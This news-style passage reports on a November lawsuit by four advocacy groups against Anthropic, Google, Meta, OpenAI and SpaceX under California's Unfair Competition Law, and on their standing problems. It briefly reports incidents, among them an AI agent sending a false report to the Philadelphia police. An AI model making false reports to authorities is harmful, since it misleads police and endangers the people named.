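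Four advocacy groups have tried to hold more companies responsible. On 12 November, four days before the state sued OpenAI, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups want an injunction because only public officials can collect penalties under this law. Unlike Bonta, they must also show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which has been required of private plaintiffs since 2004. This may be difficult for groups whose own systems no agent attacked.
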